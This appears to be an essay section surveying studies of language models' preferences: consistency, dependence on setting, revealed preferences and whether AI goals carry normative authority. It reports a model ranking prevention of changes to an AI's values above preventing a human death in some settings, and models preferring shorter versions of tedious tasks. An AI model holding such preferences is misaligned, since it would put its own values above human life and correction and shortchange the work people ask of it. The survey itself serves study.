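A model with lasting goals should at least have consistent preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They looked for loops, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would produce a loop in a quarter of sets of three outcomes, but the rate in the largest models was below 1%.

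The researchers concluded that value systems emerge in language models as they grow. The models' consistent ranking of outcomes is weaker evidence than this conclusion suggests, because a model could have such a ranking and do nothing to bring any of the outcomes about. The experiment asked models questions about outcomes, so it tested none of the four properties directly.

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether models rank outcomes the same way in different settings. They gave five models 50 outcomes to compare, sometimes with no setting and sometimes as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall order hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings. But 60.8% of the outcomes moved significantly in the ranking between at least one pair of settings.

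The trade-offs changed more. For the typical pair of outcomes, the largest ratio between the values a model gave them was 2.47 times the smallest, so a model that valued one outcome at twice the other in one setting might value it at about five times the other in another setting. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other settings. A safety test that used only one setting could therefore have produced an alarming or a reassuring result, depending on the setting.

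Trhlik and colleagues don't determine whether the model's preferences changed or only its guess about what the user expected. Some variation is also normal in people, whose choices depend on how a question is framed. But in a separate experiment on ranking countries, rewording the question had much less effect than changing the setting, so careless phrasing doesn't explain the result.

Consistency also depends on what researchers ask. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) tested whether models changed their choices in everyday dilemmas once the prompt named the values at stake. Larger models typically kept their choices more often. Models with alignment training did too, with one exception. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) instead asked six models for amounts of money. If a traveller would pay $300 for one flight and $250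 for another, she should be willing to pay $50 to swap the second for the first. The models' answers to such questions showed large inconsistencies. But the models were estimating what other people want, so their answers are only indirect evidence about their own preferences.

### Choices that models have to carry out

People don't always do what they say they prefer, and the same may be true of models. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) compared the principles that models state with their choices in concrete scenarios, and treated the choices as revealed preferences. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) objects that the scenarios were hypothetical. When a model is merely told that it controls a runaway trolley, its choice has no real consequences.

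In one set of experiments, 20 models had to start work on whichever task they chose. They chose the shorter version of a job more often when it was tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. The gap was wider in more capable models. A general habit of brevity can't explain the gap, because it would affect both kinds of job equally.

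The models also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. They most preferred questions the researchers had built from what models write when told to write anything they like. Wang and colleagues call this a preference for "leisure" and argue that training objectives don't easily explain it. Writing quality may explain at least part of it, since the study found that models prefer well-written prompts. A language model helped to write the leisure questions, while the others came from the public website Quora.

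These choices affect what the model does next, so they are better evidence than answers about parrots. They are weaker evidence of breadth, because each experiment measured a different preference, although the test of tedium covered three dull tasks: sorting words, converting temperatures and converting Roman numerals. They are also poor evidence of initiative, because the experimenters offered the choice. A model that picks the shorter list when asked might still sort the longer one without complaint if nobody gave it an alternative.

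### Roles or dispositions

On one reading of these results, a model's goals belong to the roles that its prompts call up, as janus's simulator essay suggests. Drexler's exceptions, which include models that imitate people who want to survive, also fit this reading. If so, a model's goal should change when the setting changes, and should usually end when the model gets a new instruction. Models from different companies should also share many preferences, because they learned from similar text.

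On the other reading, training forms lasting dispositions in the weights. A goal of this kind should show up in many settings, including ones where no character would be expected to have it. It should survive a change of role and some contrary instructions, and further training should remove it more reliably than a new prompt would.

The CoinRun network clearly had a disposition without a role, since it was not trained on text and had no character to play. The evidence on language models is more mixed. The changes between a school essay and a video script fit the role reading, as does an agent's readiness to continue another agent's drift. The stable order of Everitt's models across tasks fits the disposition reading, although it concerns how fully they use their abilities, not which outcomes they favour.

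Some results fit both views. The 0.96 correlation could reflect a lasting set of values, but it could also arise because the list included nuclear war and a cure for Alzheimer's disease, which almost any character would rank the same way. Wang and colleagues found that models from ten providers had similar preferences about questions, which could come from shared text or from similar training afterwards. We would also expect a dislike of tedious work from a model that had read a great deal about people's jobs.

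The two readings may describe different parts of the same process. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe to predict which tasks a model prefers in its default role as an assistant. The model's preferences changed under other personas, but the probe still predicted them to some extent. A model may therefore have one lasting mechanism for judging options, while the role affects what that mechanism favours. The assistant is also a role, and if training makes a model return to it in nearly every conversation, the role's goals will be hard to distinguish from the model's own dispositions.

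An experiment could better distinguish the readings by starting from one suspected goal, such as avoiding tedious work. Researchers would give the model unrelated jobs in several roles, offer it no choice, and tell it to finish every item. If it cut the tedious parts short in every job and role but did equally long creative parts in full, the goal would pass the tests of breadth, initiative and persistence, which would be good evidence of a disposition. None of the studies above tests one model in all these ways.

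### Authority to decide what matters

Saying that an AI's goals aren't its own can also mean that they don't count when people decide how things should be. In *The Art of Wanting* (2026), the computer scientist David Bau calls this a lack of normative authority. He writes that a plant wants sunlight in the way a thermostat wants a certain temperature, but nobody consults a houseplant about urban planning, however good it is at finding the sun. He thinks AI will lack the same authority even if it becomes very good at identifying goals.

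Andy Jones, who works at the AI company Anthropic, replied that he is "a plant growing towards the sun". He doesn't notice any rich inner process behind his own wants, and suspects that something much simpler could produce the same behaviour. Bau answered that his argument doesn't depend on inner experience. He said people's choices carry authority because people have to live with the results and can be harmed by them, whereas AI has "no skin in the game".

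Boudry also appealed to stakes, but to explain why programs lack goals like those of animals. Bau's claim is about whose goals should count, which no test of behaviour could settle. A burglar who persistently pursues your jewellery still has no say over who gets it. A patient's wishes about her operation count even while she is under anaesthetic and pursuing nothing.

It is less clear that authority comes from having something to lose. One of Bau's readers replied that a developer could give an agent a stake by tying its survival to a bank account. If that worked, Bau's argument would imply that the agent's wants now counted, which few people would accept. We also expect a judge to step aside from a case in which she has a personal stake. Her authority comes from the people who agreed to let judges decide, and they could in principle give some of that authority to a machine that wanted nothing.
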